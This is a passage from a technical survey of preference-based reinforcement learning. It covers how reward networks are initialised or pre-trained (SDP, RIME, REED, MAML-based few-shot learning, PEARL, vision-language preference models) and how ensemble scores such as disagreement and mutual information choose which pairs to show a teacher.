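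The value zero gives the preference predictor no information, for the same reason that 0.4 doesn't. The choice of states matters instead, and two of Muslimani and Taylor's tests support this. Final performance on the Walker was significantly worse when they pre-trained on random noise instead of real transitions. The method failed when they took the transitions from a fully trained agent, so that good behaviour started with a reward of zero. The second result suggests a risk in giving every visited state the same starting reward, since exploration may reach some good ones.

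The main experiment added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF (which adds pseudo-labels) and MRN (which adjusts the reward network according to how well the critic does). It covered nine tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs per condition. SDP significantly improved final performance or the area under the learning curve in 23 of the 36 comparisons and made none significantly worse. With two tests per comparison at the 5% level, chance would produce about four significant results at most, so the overall effect is real.

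It is uneven, though. All four algorithms improved on the Cartpole, the Walker and Meta-World's Hammer task, but only one of the four did on the Cheetah, Door-lock or Window-open. PEBBLE gained on eight of the nine tasks and MRN on four. With 100 labels on the Walker, SDP raised PEBBLE's final return from 174 to 490, which is a large gain but still only about half the maximum. (Two sets of p-values for Door-unlock seem to have changed places: a rise in success from 26% to 36% counts as significant and one from 20% to 80% doesn't. Swapping them back leaves the total at 23.)

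Muslimani and Taylor gave the baselines the same 50,000 transitions, so SDP's advantage isn't just extra experience. But they gave this data to the baselines' reward models as well as their agents. If it entered the pool of possible queries, the baselines may have used labels on clips of flailing robots that SDP kept out of its own pool. The pre-trained weights seem to contribute, since the final return was only 104 in a Walker test that put the zero-reward transitions into the buffer but skipped the reward network's pre-training.

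SDP doesn't always need data from the task itself. On three tasks, it worked about as well with transitions from a half-trained policy for a related task with the same robot. On the Walker, 5,000 transitions gave the worst results, while 15,000 did about as well as 50,000 or slightly worse.

Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP in a user study, which is rare in this field. Of the sixteen volunteers, seven did a pendulum task with 40 labels and twelve did Cartpole with 48 (three did both). Each volunteer taught one SDP agent and one PEBBLE agent per task. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because they need few labels, and twelve of the sixteen volunteers had a background in AI or machine learning, so the study shows only that SDP's gain holds with human labels on easy problems.

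### Starting from the exploration reward: RIME

A reward network with flat output cannot guide the agent until labels arrive. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start the network from a reward the agent has already learned to pursue.

PEBBLE's performance drops sharply when it switches from exploration to the task. PEBBLE keeps the policy at that point but resets the critic. The new critic learns from a reward network trained on only one batch of labels, and its bad estimates undo much of what the policy had learned. The drop was clearest when some of the labels were wrong.

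RIME therefore trains the reward network during exploration to predict the exploration reward, $r^{\text{int}}$, which the program first rescales to fit the range of the network's final tanh:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}} - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the exploration rewards, and the actual limits lie just inside ±1. Take the walking robot from the previous section, which earned −3.00 for lying in a familiar position and 0.41 for lurching into a new one. If the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, these become −0.33 and 0.80. When the task begins, the policy, the critic and the reward network all reflect the same goal, so RIME can keep all three.

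The warm start also supports a filter for wrong labels. RIME ignores labels to which the network assigns a very low probability and reverses those with a probability below 0.001. Such a filter only works if the network's predictions are already somewhat accurate.

Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts separately on two tasks, with a scripted teacher that gave 10% or 30% wrong answers. The table shows the average return on the Walker and success rate on Button-press, over five runs:

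| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button-press, 10% wrong | Button-press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The warm start alone adds only 72 on the Walker, which is about the size of the standard error. Combined with the filter, it adds 221 and 284 on the same task. The table supports the claim that the warm start helps the filter when labels are scarce and some are wrong, which is narrower than Cheng and colleagues' claim that it is crucial for using few labels. They didn't test it separately with correct labels.

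They also asked five students with no robotics background to teach the Hopper a backflip. With 100 labels, nearly 40% of which disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, RIME learned to do several flips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. That trial used the full method, so it can't isolate the effect of the warm start either.

Starting from novelty assumes that the task requires movement, as walking, hammering and the other tasks in these experiments do. If the goal were to hold a pole still, the first labels would have to undo the initial reward. *SPEAR* (2026) starts from a more specific guess about the task. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes a rough reward program from a task description. The agent trains on that program's output while preference labels accumulate, then switches to the learned reward once its score stops improving. The reward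 network's starting weights then matter less, because the network has trained on labels before the agent uses its reward.

### Learning a representation first

A program can pretrain the reward network's inner layers instead of choosing its initial outputs, and then learn the outputs from the preference labels. It can pretrain those layers on earlier tasks, which the next section covers, or use only unlabelled experience from the current task.

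*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called REED. The network turns the state and the action into separate lists of numbers and combines them into one code. A simple layer then uses this code to predict the code of the next state. Training on this prediction uses every transition in the buffer and no labels. The reward is a linear function of the same combined code, so actions with similar outcomes tend to get similar rewards, and a label about one also helps train the reward for the others. REED repeats this training before each feedback session, including the first.

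There are two versions. The distillation version pulls the predicted code towards the true one, and the contrastive version has to pick out the true next state from several candidates. Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500. Their own results only partly agree. The scores below are returns averaged over training, as a fraction of what SAC earns with the true reward, over ten runs:

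| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The tenfold saving holds on the Quadruped with REED's distillation version, but the contrastive version does worse there than plain PEBBLE. On the other two tasks, REED comes fairly close to the tenfold saving. The gains at 50 labels are still large in five of the six cases, although MRN scores 0.83 on the Quadruped, better than either version of REED.

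On Meta-World the gains are smaller, and the distillation version fails. Successive states there look so similar that the network can predict the next code almost perfectly by giving every state the same code. The reward is then the same everywhere, and training on labels can't change that without rebuilding the layers underneath. The contrastive version avoids this because it has to pick out the right state, which would be impossible if the codes were identical. With 2,500 labels on Button-press, it raised PEBBLE's score from 0.37 to 0.49.

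*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) applies a similar dynamics-based objective to a large pre-trained model. The method fine-tunes the model's image-and-text representations with this objective and a few teacher labels. It then uses these representations to generate its own noisy labels and queries the teacher only for uncertain cases.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* removes the reward network altogether. Its method first learns from a large set of recorded experience without rewards. It produces an embedding $\mathbf{B}(s)$, a list of numbers for each state, and a policy that takes a second list $z$ as an extra input. For each $z$, the policy aims to earn a high reward under $\mathbf{B}(s)^\top z$. To specify a task, the program only has to find the right $z$, which has a few hundred numbers at most. If $\bar{\mathbf{B}}_A$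 is the average embedding over segment $A$, the preference predictor becomes

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z^\top(\bar{\mathbf{B}}_A - \bar{\mathbf{B}}_B)}}$$

This formula assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the embedding and that the embedding's components are uncorrelated and equally scaled. With the embedding fixed, the loss is convex in the task vector $z$, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The quality of the result therefore depends on the embedding rather than on where the search for $z$ starts.

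Searching for $z$ with the embedding fixed gave an average return of 533 on four Walker tasks. Fine-tuning the embedding on the labels as well raised it to 763. With fine-tuning, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance on the Quadruped tasks by only about 10%. Fitting an ordinary reward network to the preferences and using it to find $z$ worked less well, because the network's predictions bunched in the middle of the true range.

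The fine-tuned method does poorly when the recorded experience doesn't cover what the task requires. It scored 6 out of 1,000 on a task where a point has to reach the bottom right corner of a square, because the recorded experience rarely included that corner. The method also learns entirely from recordings, so the agent can't collect the missing experience itself.

### What happens to the first queries

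Many systems choose queries by ensemble disagreement, but some of these initialisations make that disagreement zero for every pair. If each network $i$ gives every state the same reward, the two segments of any pair have equal reward sums, so every predicted preference $P_i$ is 0.5. This holds even if the three networks output different constants, such as 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. A rule that picks the predictions closest to 0.5 cannot distinguish between pairs either, because they all tie.

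In practice the fit is never exact, and near zero the predictor is approximately

$$P_i[A \succ B] \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_i(A) - R_i(B)}{4}$$

If one network scores the steps of $A$ 0.002 higher than those of $B$, the sums over 50 steps differ by 0.1 and the prediction is 0.525. The program can rank pairs by such differences, but the ranking then mostly reflects small regression errors.

Disagreement can also be zero in RIME, even though its starting reward is not flat. If all three networks have learned the same exploration reward and score $A$ 1.0 higher than $B$, each predicts a probability of 0.731 that the teacher prefers $A$, so they don't disagree. Random networks also contain no information about the task, but they tend to disagree more about clips that differ a lot, which at least favours pairs a teacher can tell apart.

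The methods differ in how exposed they are:

| Method | Output before the first label | What keeps the networks different | How it chooses queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Uneven, different in each network | Random starting weights | Disagreement |
| Verma and Kambhampati | 0.4 on all visited states | Not described | Not described |
| SDP | About 0 on random behaviour | Random weights before pre-training | At random on the Control Suite, by disagreement on Meta-World |
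| RIME | Rescaled exploration reward | Random weights before pre-training | Disagreement |
| REED | Untrained linear layer on a learned code | A separate code for each network | Disagreement |

Verma and Kambhampati's method is the most at risk of losing disagreement between the networks, because it flattens their predictions on the same states that supply the first queries. SDP takes its queries from newer behaviour, on which the networks haven't been trained to agree. Disagreement might be highest on the clips least like random behaviour, which would be useful, but Muslimani and Taylor didn't measure it. REED is the least at risk of the pre-trained methods, since each network has its own encoding and its reward layer is still untrained. The approach without a reward network doesn't face this risk, as it has no ensemble and uses a fixed set of labels.

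None of these papers measures how much its ensemble disagrees before the first label. The nearest evidence comes from reward models for language, which usually start from one large pre-trained model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), the ensemble members were copies of one such model with different random last layers, and choosing queries by disagreement gave no significant gain. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agree much more when they share a pre-training run. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trained small add-ons to a shared model, found them too similar despite their random starting weights, and added a loss term to make them differ more.

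*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on one shared foundation and still found meaningful disagreement among them. Sharing a starting point therefore reduces diversity without always removing it. The robot networks are also much smaller, so pre-training each one separately, from its own random weights and on its own sample of the data, takes very little compute.

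A simpler precaution is to choose the first batch at random and use uncertainty only once the networks have learned something from it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) starts this way because its early reward model is unreliable, though it uses direct reward labels instead of comparisons. On a maze task, starting with 64 random labels, the method reached 80% of the full-feedback return with 0.060% of the full feedback. Starting with 400 random labels raised that to 0.067%, or only about 12% more labels.

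## Pre-training the reward network on earlier tasks

Rewards for different manipulation tasks have a lot in common. To open a window or close a door, a robot arm must reach the object, make contact and move it the right way. A reward network that has learned this from earlier tasks should need fewer labels to learn the reward for a new task.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pre-train the reward network on comparisons from earlier tasks and then adapt it to a new task with a small number of labels. They report that this cuts the labels needed on Meta-World by a factor of 20. Most earlier work instead tried to learn more from each query by selecting queries carefully.

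Hejna and Sadigh use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general algorithm from 2017, to search for starting weights from which a little training leads to the right reward for whichever task comes next. Training one network on all the earlier comparisons at once would be simpler, but the tasks conflict. The preferred clips show the arm opening the window in one task and closing it in another, and the network's input doesn't include the goal. Training on both gives a compromise that may suit neither.

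### How MAML works

MAML has an inner step and an outer step. The inner step adapts the starting weights $\psi$ to one earlier task $i$, using its labels $D_i$:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

where $L$ is the usual preference loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer step then changes the starting weights so as to lower the loss *after* adaptation, summed over the $N$ earlier tasks:

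$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

with its own step size $\beta$. Ordinary training on the pooled tasks would use $L(\psi, D_i)$ in the sum, which is the loss before any adaptation.

The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a clip's total reward is $wx$, where $x$ is how far the gripper moves to the right and $w$ is the network's only weight. In one earlier task, the teacher prefers a clip that goes 2 units further right than the other, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2w})$. In another, the teacher prefers a clip that goes 1 unit further left, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{w})$. Start at $w = 0$ with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$:

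| | Rightward task | Leftward task |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss at $w=0$ | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| Weight after the inner step | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Loss before the inner step | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss after the inner step | 0.313 | 0.576 |
| Slope at the adapted weight | −0.538 | +0.438 |
| Effect of $w$ on the adapted weight | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Contribution to the outer slope | −0.269 | +0.383 |

The second-to-last row is $1-\alpha L''(w)$. Moving $w$ also changes the slope used in the inner step, so the adapted weight moves less than $w$ does. Multiplying this row by the one above gives the last row.

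The slopes at $w = 0$ sum to −0.50, so pooled training moves $w$ to 0.25. The contributions in the last row sum to +0.114, so MAML moves $w$ to −0.057. After one inner step on each task, the total loss is 0.883 from MAML's starting weight, 0.889 from the original one and 0.929 from the pooled one. The rightward task has a steep slope and adapts quickly from almost any starting weight, so MAML moves the starting weight slightly towards the task that adapts slowly.

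The real reward networks are the same size as PEBBLE's. Each pre-training update uses four tasks, with 32 comparisons per task for the inner step and 32 for the outer step. The program learns the inner step sizes along with the weights.

### Labels for the earlier tasks

For Meta-World, Hejna and Sadigh used ten earlier tasks, each with 25 variations in object and goal positions. They recorded 52 episodes per variation, with some noise in the actions. Of these, 15 came from the scripted expert for that variation, 25 from policies for other variations of the same task, and 10 from the expert for a different task, while 2 were random. The recordings therefore include near misses and competent but irrelevant behaviour as well as successes.

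They then drew 6,000 random pairs per variation and labelled them with the task's true reward, for a total of 1.5 million labels. None of these labels came from a person, and a later section discusses how to count them.

If an earlier task has a trained policy but no reward function, the program can label that policy's behaviour as preferable to behaviour from policies for other tasks, much as Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled demonstrations as preferable to the agent's early play. Human labels from earlier projects would also work.

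### Adapting to the new task

On the new task, each feedback session has four steps:

1. The program chooses queries, at random in the first session and by ensemble disagreement afterwards, and the teacher labels them.
2. It resets the reward networks to their pre-trained weights, discarding everything they learned in earlier sessions.
3. It refits them to all the labels collected so far, in at most 40 MAML steps, and stops once they predict 95% of the labels correctly. If 40 steps aren't enough, training continues with Adam, a standard optimiser.
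4. SAC trains the policy until the next session. Each time it draws a stored transition, the program computes the reward with the current networks.

Resetting the reward networks to their pre-trained weights before each refit is unusual. In the Window Close experiment, the teacher gives 8 labels per session. The first 8 might only compare clips in which the arm is near the window with clips in which it is far away, so the networks would learn to reward being near. Without a reset, the second session would start from those adapted weights, which MAML never optimised as a starting point, and their mistakes could persist wherever later labels didn't correct them. The program instead returns to the pre-trained weights and fits all 16 labels together. Refitting takes little compute, since there are only 200 labels even at the end.

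To test the effect of resetting the reward network to its pre-trained weights, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline called *Init*, which starts from the same weights but never returns to them. On Meta-World, it generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. So pre-training helps even without the reset, and re-adaptation adds to it. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the reset itself, because Init also updates its weights with Adam instead of MAML's learned steps.

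### Results in simulation

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks outside the ten earlier ones, with a scripted teacher and five seeds per method. The budgets were 200 labels for Window Close and Door Close, 500 for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. They set each budget at a twentieth of what they took to be PEBBLE's largest for that task. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 10 to 17 minutes to give 200 labels.

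The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks, and it matched the final performance of SAC with the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same small budgets, but with 20 times as many labels it did about as well as the pre-trained method. Halving the pre-trained method's budgets made little difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, so the ratio might be closer to 40 on those tasks. Both ratios compare budgets that the experimenters chose in advance, rather than the fewest labels each method needs.

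The baseline was a slightly modified PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh left out the exploration phase for every method because they found that it helped little on robot manipulation. They also changed the segment length to 25 steps and held feedback sessions more often, and they report that these two changes improved PEBBLE. The missing exploration phase probably can't explain a twentyfold difference, but without it the comparison is more a test of pre-training against random initialisation than against the full PEBBLE method.

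In a locomotion test, the Cheetah had to run at 1.5 m/s after pre-training on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 m/s. The method converged after about 100 labels, while PEBBLE was not close to converging with 1,000. Init did almost as well as the full method here, probably because the new speed lies halfway between two earlier ones, 1.25 and 1.75 m/s, so the pre-trained network needs only a small adjustment.

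Another Cheetah experiment compared learning from preferences with learning from examples of success, using 200 example states in place of 200 comparisons. Even with states from an expert policy, learning from examples was slower and gave a worse final result than learning from preferences. It failed completely with states from a random policy that had been edited to have the right speed, because the joint positions were still wrong for running.

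### Results on a physical robot

Hejna and Sadigh then tested the method on a Franka Panda arm, which had to move its gripper to an unknown position or push a 5 cm block to one. The pre-training tasks were the same two tasks with other goal positions, up to 75 for reaching and 16 for pushing. The policies learned in simulation from a scripted teacher, with 200 labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, and then ran on the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in metres, plus or minus the reported spread:

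| Task and goal | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.105 ± 0.056 |
| Reach, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.067 |
| Push, first goal | 0.188 ± 0.175 | 0.280 ± 0.065 |
| Push, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.035 | 0.173 ± 0.097 |

The few-shot method got closer to the goal in all four cases, but none of its averages met Hejna and Sadigh's definition of success, which was ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. Some of the error comes from moving a simulated policy to a real robot, and the cameras located the block less accurately on one side of the table. Each reaching goal had only four training runs, and each pushing goal had two. The experiment supports ranking the few-shot method higher, but it doesn't show that the robot had learned either task well.

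### When the earlier tasks mislead

Pre-training can also steer the agent away from a simple solution. When a person supplied the labels for Door Close, PEBBLE made progress, although it had failed completely on Window Close. Hejna and Sadigh explain that an arm can close a door by slamming into it, whereas their pre-trained network rewards grasping the handle first. The network presumably learned this from earlier tasks that required a grip.

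They also expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they didn't test this. The switch to Adam after 40 steps offers some protection, because the networks can still learn labels that the earlier tasks make hard to fit. But in states that no label covers, the networks may still give rewards suited to some other task. Random weights would make those rewards arbitrary, whereas pre-trained weights may make them consistently wrong, and an agent can learn to maximise a consistently wrong reward very effectively.

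Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, use a few preferences to change the style of a robot that can already do a task. They found that recent methods overfit the reward model to the new labels, after which the agent could no longer do the original task. Their remedy models the change in style with a small number of new weights, in the form of low-rank matrices. Because there are fewer weights to adjust, a few labels can do less damage to the reward model. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, for example, a full update can change 65,536 weights, while a rank-4 update is the product of a 256×4 matrix and a 4×256 matrix, which have only 2,048 weights between them.

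### Transferring labels instead of weights

A system can also reuse the earlier labels directly, by working out which clips from the new task correspond to which clips from an old one. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, do this with *optimal transport*, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Clips from different tasks may have different state variables, so the program only measures distances between clips from the same task. It looks for a matching $T$ that minimises

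$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| d_s(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j, y_{j'}) \right|^2 T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

where $x_i$ are clips from the old task, $y_j$ are clips from the new one, and $T_{ij}$ is the strength of the match between $x_i$ and $y_j$. If two old clips are far apart, their matches should be far apart too. Each new pair then gets a weighted average of the old labels:

$$z(y_j, y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}\, z(x_i, x_{i'})$$

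For instance, if $y_1$ matches only $x_1$ and $y_2$ matches only $x_3$, the new pair takes the label of $x_1$ and $x_3$. The program rescales the averages and rounds them to one preference or the other.

This needs very few labels from earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues used four clips from each one, usually two from an expert policy and two from a random policy, which makes six pairs. But the matching depends entirely on the pattern of distances between clips. If the two good clips were as far apart as the two bad ones, and every good clip were equally far from every bad one, swapping the groups would give an equally good match and could reverse the labels.

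Across eight pairs of Meta-World tasks, 76.9% of the transferred labels were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. Policies trained on them succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for policies trained on scripted labels. To cope with the wrong labels, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reward instead of a single number. Without this, the success rate was 76.5%. Accuracy was higher for more similar tasks, and performance fell on locomotion tasks, where the gap between tasks was large.

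PEARL's transfer step needs no labels on the new task, but it learns from recorded experience. On Meta-World, that experience came from PEBBLE runs that used 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels on the same task. An agent starting from scratch would not have these recordings, which already included behaviour learned from those labels.

PrefO2O does the matching while the agent learns, so it doesn't need such recordings. Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels for each of two or three earlier tasks and trained an encoder that turns each clip into a list of numbers. PrefO2O subtracts one clip's list from the other's and matches pairs of clips by these differences. It weights each transferred label by how strongly the matched labels agree and how closely the new pair resembles the earlier ones. If 90% of the matched weight favours one answer and the new pair is as unusual as the average earlier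 pair, the label's weight is $0.9 \times e^{-1} = 0.33$.

Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or outperformed training with scripted labels on the new task. Transferring from a different robot arm lowered its success rate by only 5 to 15 percentage points. PrefO2O also starts from a pre-trained reward model, and removing that model mostly slowed early learning. On several tasks, the agent without it caught up once it had enough transferred labels. On a physical arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and picked up and placed an object in 6 of 10. An adapted version of PEARL succeeded in 2 and 1 attempts, respectively.

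They also tested Hejna and Sadigh's method with the same earlier labels and 100 human labels on the new task, and it did poorly throughout. In most of these tests it had only 300 labels for pre-training, a five-thousandth of the number Hejna and Sadigh used. (Wang and colleagues give that number as about ten thousand, which is far too low.) The result is weak evidence about the method as designed, but it suggests that MAML needs plenty of earlier data before it saves labels on a new task.

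### Using language to connect tasks

A description in words can identify a new task directly, whereas MAML has to infer it from the task's labels and PEARL from distances between clips.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask the teacher for a reason along with each preference. Suppose the teacher always prefers the clip in which the robot picks up a large red box over the one with a small blue box. The labels can't show whether size or colour matters, but "because it picks up the large box" can. A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $v$. The program splits each clip's embedding $\phi$ into a part along that vector and a remainder:

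$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training then makes $\phi_{\parallel}$ account for the preference. The same reason gives the same vector in every task, so what the network learns about avoiding collisions in one task carries over to others. After training on three Meta-World tasks, the method transferred to a new one without further labels, and its policies on new tasks performed up to twice as well as the baselines' policies. However, giving a label with a reason takes the teacher more effort than giving an ordinary one.

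Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, need no human labels at all. Their vision-language preference model takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score, and the video with the higher score is the preferred one. It learns from three sorts of automatically labelled pairs:

- Two videos of the task in the instruction, where an expert's attempt beats one that stops halfway, and both beat random movement.
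- Two videos of a different task, which count as equally good.
- One video of the right task and one of another, where the right task wins even if the attempt is random.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on the other five, where 97.4% of its labels agreed with a scripted teacher's. With one standard algorithm, policies that learned from 100 of the model's labels succeeded 71.0% of the time, against 62.9% for scripted labels. Two other algorithms also did slightly better on average with the model's labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scripted reward doesn't fully capture success, which is plausible because Meta-World defines the two separately. Still, the gain on Button Press is surprisingly large, since the success rate was 72.6% with scripted labels and 90.1% with the model's, although the two sets of labels agreed 93% of the time.

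The five test tasks were also fairly similar to the training tasks. They included closing a drawer and opening a window, while the training tasks included opening a drawer and closing a window, with the same arm in the same simulator. The model's accuracy could be much lower on a task less like the ones it was trained on.

Reward models trained on real robots cover a far wider range. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model learns from successful recordings to estimate progress through a task, and it also learns to choose the better of two videos. The comparisons come from successes and failures, videos of the wrong task, and successful videos with part of the action played backwards, so again nobody has to label them.

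The comparisons help most in telling good attempts from bad ones. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. How well the model followed progress within successful videos hardly changed. Using the model's rewards, a pre-trained robot policy improved from 20% to 85% success on a real task in at most 45 minutes, while the best competing reward model reached 55%.

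The model is also a good starting point for further training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections from another dataset, which raised its ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model it was built from reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

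## Scoring candidate pairs

Pre-training makes each label more useful, but the program still has to decide which pairs to show the teacher. By the last feedback session of a large PEBBLE run, at step 190,000, the replay buffer contains about 180,000 different 50-step segments, which form about 16 billion pairs. The teacher can give only 1,400 labels in the whole run.

A typical feedback session narrows the choice like this:

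1. The program draws candidate pairs at random from the replay buffer, many more than it will ask about.
2. Each reward network predicts which segment the teacher will prefer in every pair, and the program turns these predictions into a score.
3. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The teacher labels the remaining pairs.
5. The reward networks train on the new labels together with all the earlier ones.

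Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every query they showed. At that ratio, a PEBBLE session of 140 queries starts with 1,400 candidates. Scoring them with three networks takes 420,000 reward evaluations, fewer than relabelling the buffer takes late in training.

### The value of an answer

Ideally, according to Christiano and colleagues, the program would score each query by its *expected value of information*. This is the average amount by which the answer would improve the policy. Let $D$ be the labels so far, and let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ is the true reward function. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$,

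$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, D)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(\pi) \mid D, q, y\right] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

The last term is the expected return of the best policy the program could pick now, and the sum is the expected return of the best policy it could pick after receiving the answer.

Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well. Walking earns 900 under the first and 600 under the second, while hopping earns 700 under both. Without more information, the agent should walk, with an expected return of 750. A query that showed which function is right would let the agent walk under the first and hop under the second, raising the expected return to 800, so the query is worth 50. A good policy doesn't fall over, so the answer to a query about two ways of falling may leave these returns unchanged. If so, the query is worth nothing,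 even if its answer is hard to predict.

Computing this exactly would mean finding the best policy for every candidate and every possible answer. For 1,400 candidates with two answers each, that takes 2,800 complete reinforcement learning runs before one feedback session. Those runs would still give only the value of each query asked alone, and there are about $10^{196}$ ways to choose 140 queries from 1,400. Lee and colleagues call finding the optimal queries computationally intractable. Practical scores therefore ignore the policy and measure only how uncertain the answer or the reward is.

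### Scores from predicted preferences

Uniform sampling skips the scoring and asks about random pairs. Most of the alternatives use the ensemble's predictions. Let $P_i$ be network $i$'s probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and let $\bar P$ be the average over $M$ networks. Several scores also use the entropy of a yes-or-no answer,

$$h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 nats when $p = 0.5$.

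Suppose three networks all predict 0.5 for pair A, but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for pair B:

| Score | Formula | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Standard deviation of the $P_i$ | 0 | 0.327 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | $h(\bar P)$ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Volume removal | $\min(\bar P,\, 1-\bar P)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | $h(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i h(P_i)$ | 0 | 0.245 |

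The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so they have the same entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is but not why. For pair A, every network predicts 0.5. For pair B, two of the networks make fairly confident but opposite predictions, and the teacher's label will show that at least one of them is wrong.

Disagreement measures only this conflict between networks. Christiano et al. and B-Pref use the variance (0.107 for pair B) instead of the standard deviation, but both rank pairs in the same order.

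Mutual information is the unpredictability of the answer minus the part that would remain even if the correct network were known. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which uses the same idea outside reinforcement learning, gives the example of asking people to label a neutral word such as "table". Their answers will vary, but the variation is mostly noise, which the subtraction removes.

If the three networks start out equally credible and the teacher prefers the first segment of pair B, Bayes' rule changes their credibilities to 7%, 33% and 60%. Either answer to pair A leaves them at a third each. Pair B's score of 0.245 nats equals 0.35 bits, about a third of the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide. The score comes from older work on Bayesian active learning. Bıyık and colleagues adapted it to learning rewards from preferences in 2020, using linear reward models, which are much simpler than deep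 networks.

Volume removal (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) scores a query by the total weight it is certain to remove from the reward functions, whichever answer the teacher gives. Each answer reduces the weight of the functions that predicted the opposite. With the Bradley–Terry predictor, this score depends only on the average prediction, so volume removal shares entropy's weakness. A clip paired with a copy of itself gets the highest possible score, because every network predicts 0.5.

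Implementations also differ in how they compute entropy. B-Pref uses a single network's prediction. If that network predicts 0.1 for pair B, the score is 0.325, and the program selects pair A instead. Averaging the three networks' separate entropies gives 0.448 for pair B, which also ranks it below pair A. The two pairs get equal scores only when entropy is computed from the averaged prediction.

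A label can still be useful when disagreement is zero. The three networks may agree on pair A because the two clips are equally good, or because none of the networks has learned anything about them yet. In the second case, the teacher may have a clear preference, and the label would change all three networks. Disagreement and mutual information can't distinguish these cases because they only compare the networks with each other. The flat starting rewards described earlier create this risk.

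The two scores usually rank pairs similarly. When the networks differ only a little, mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of the } P_i}{2\,\bar P\,(1-\bar P)}$$

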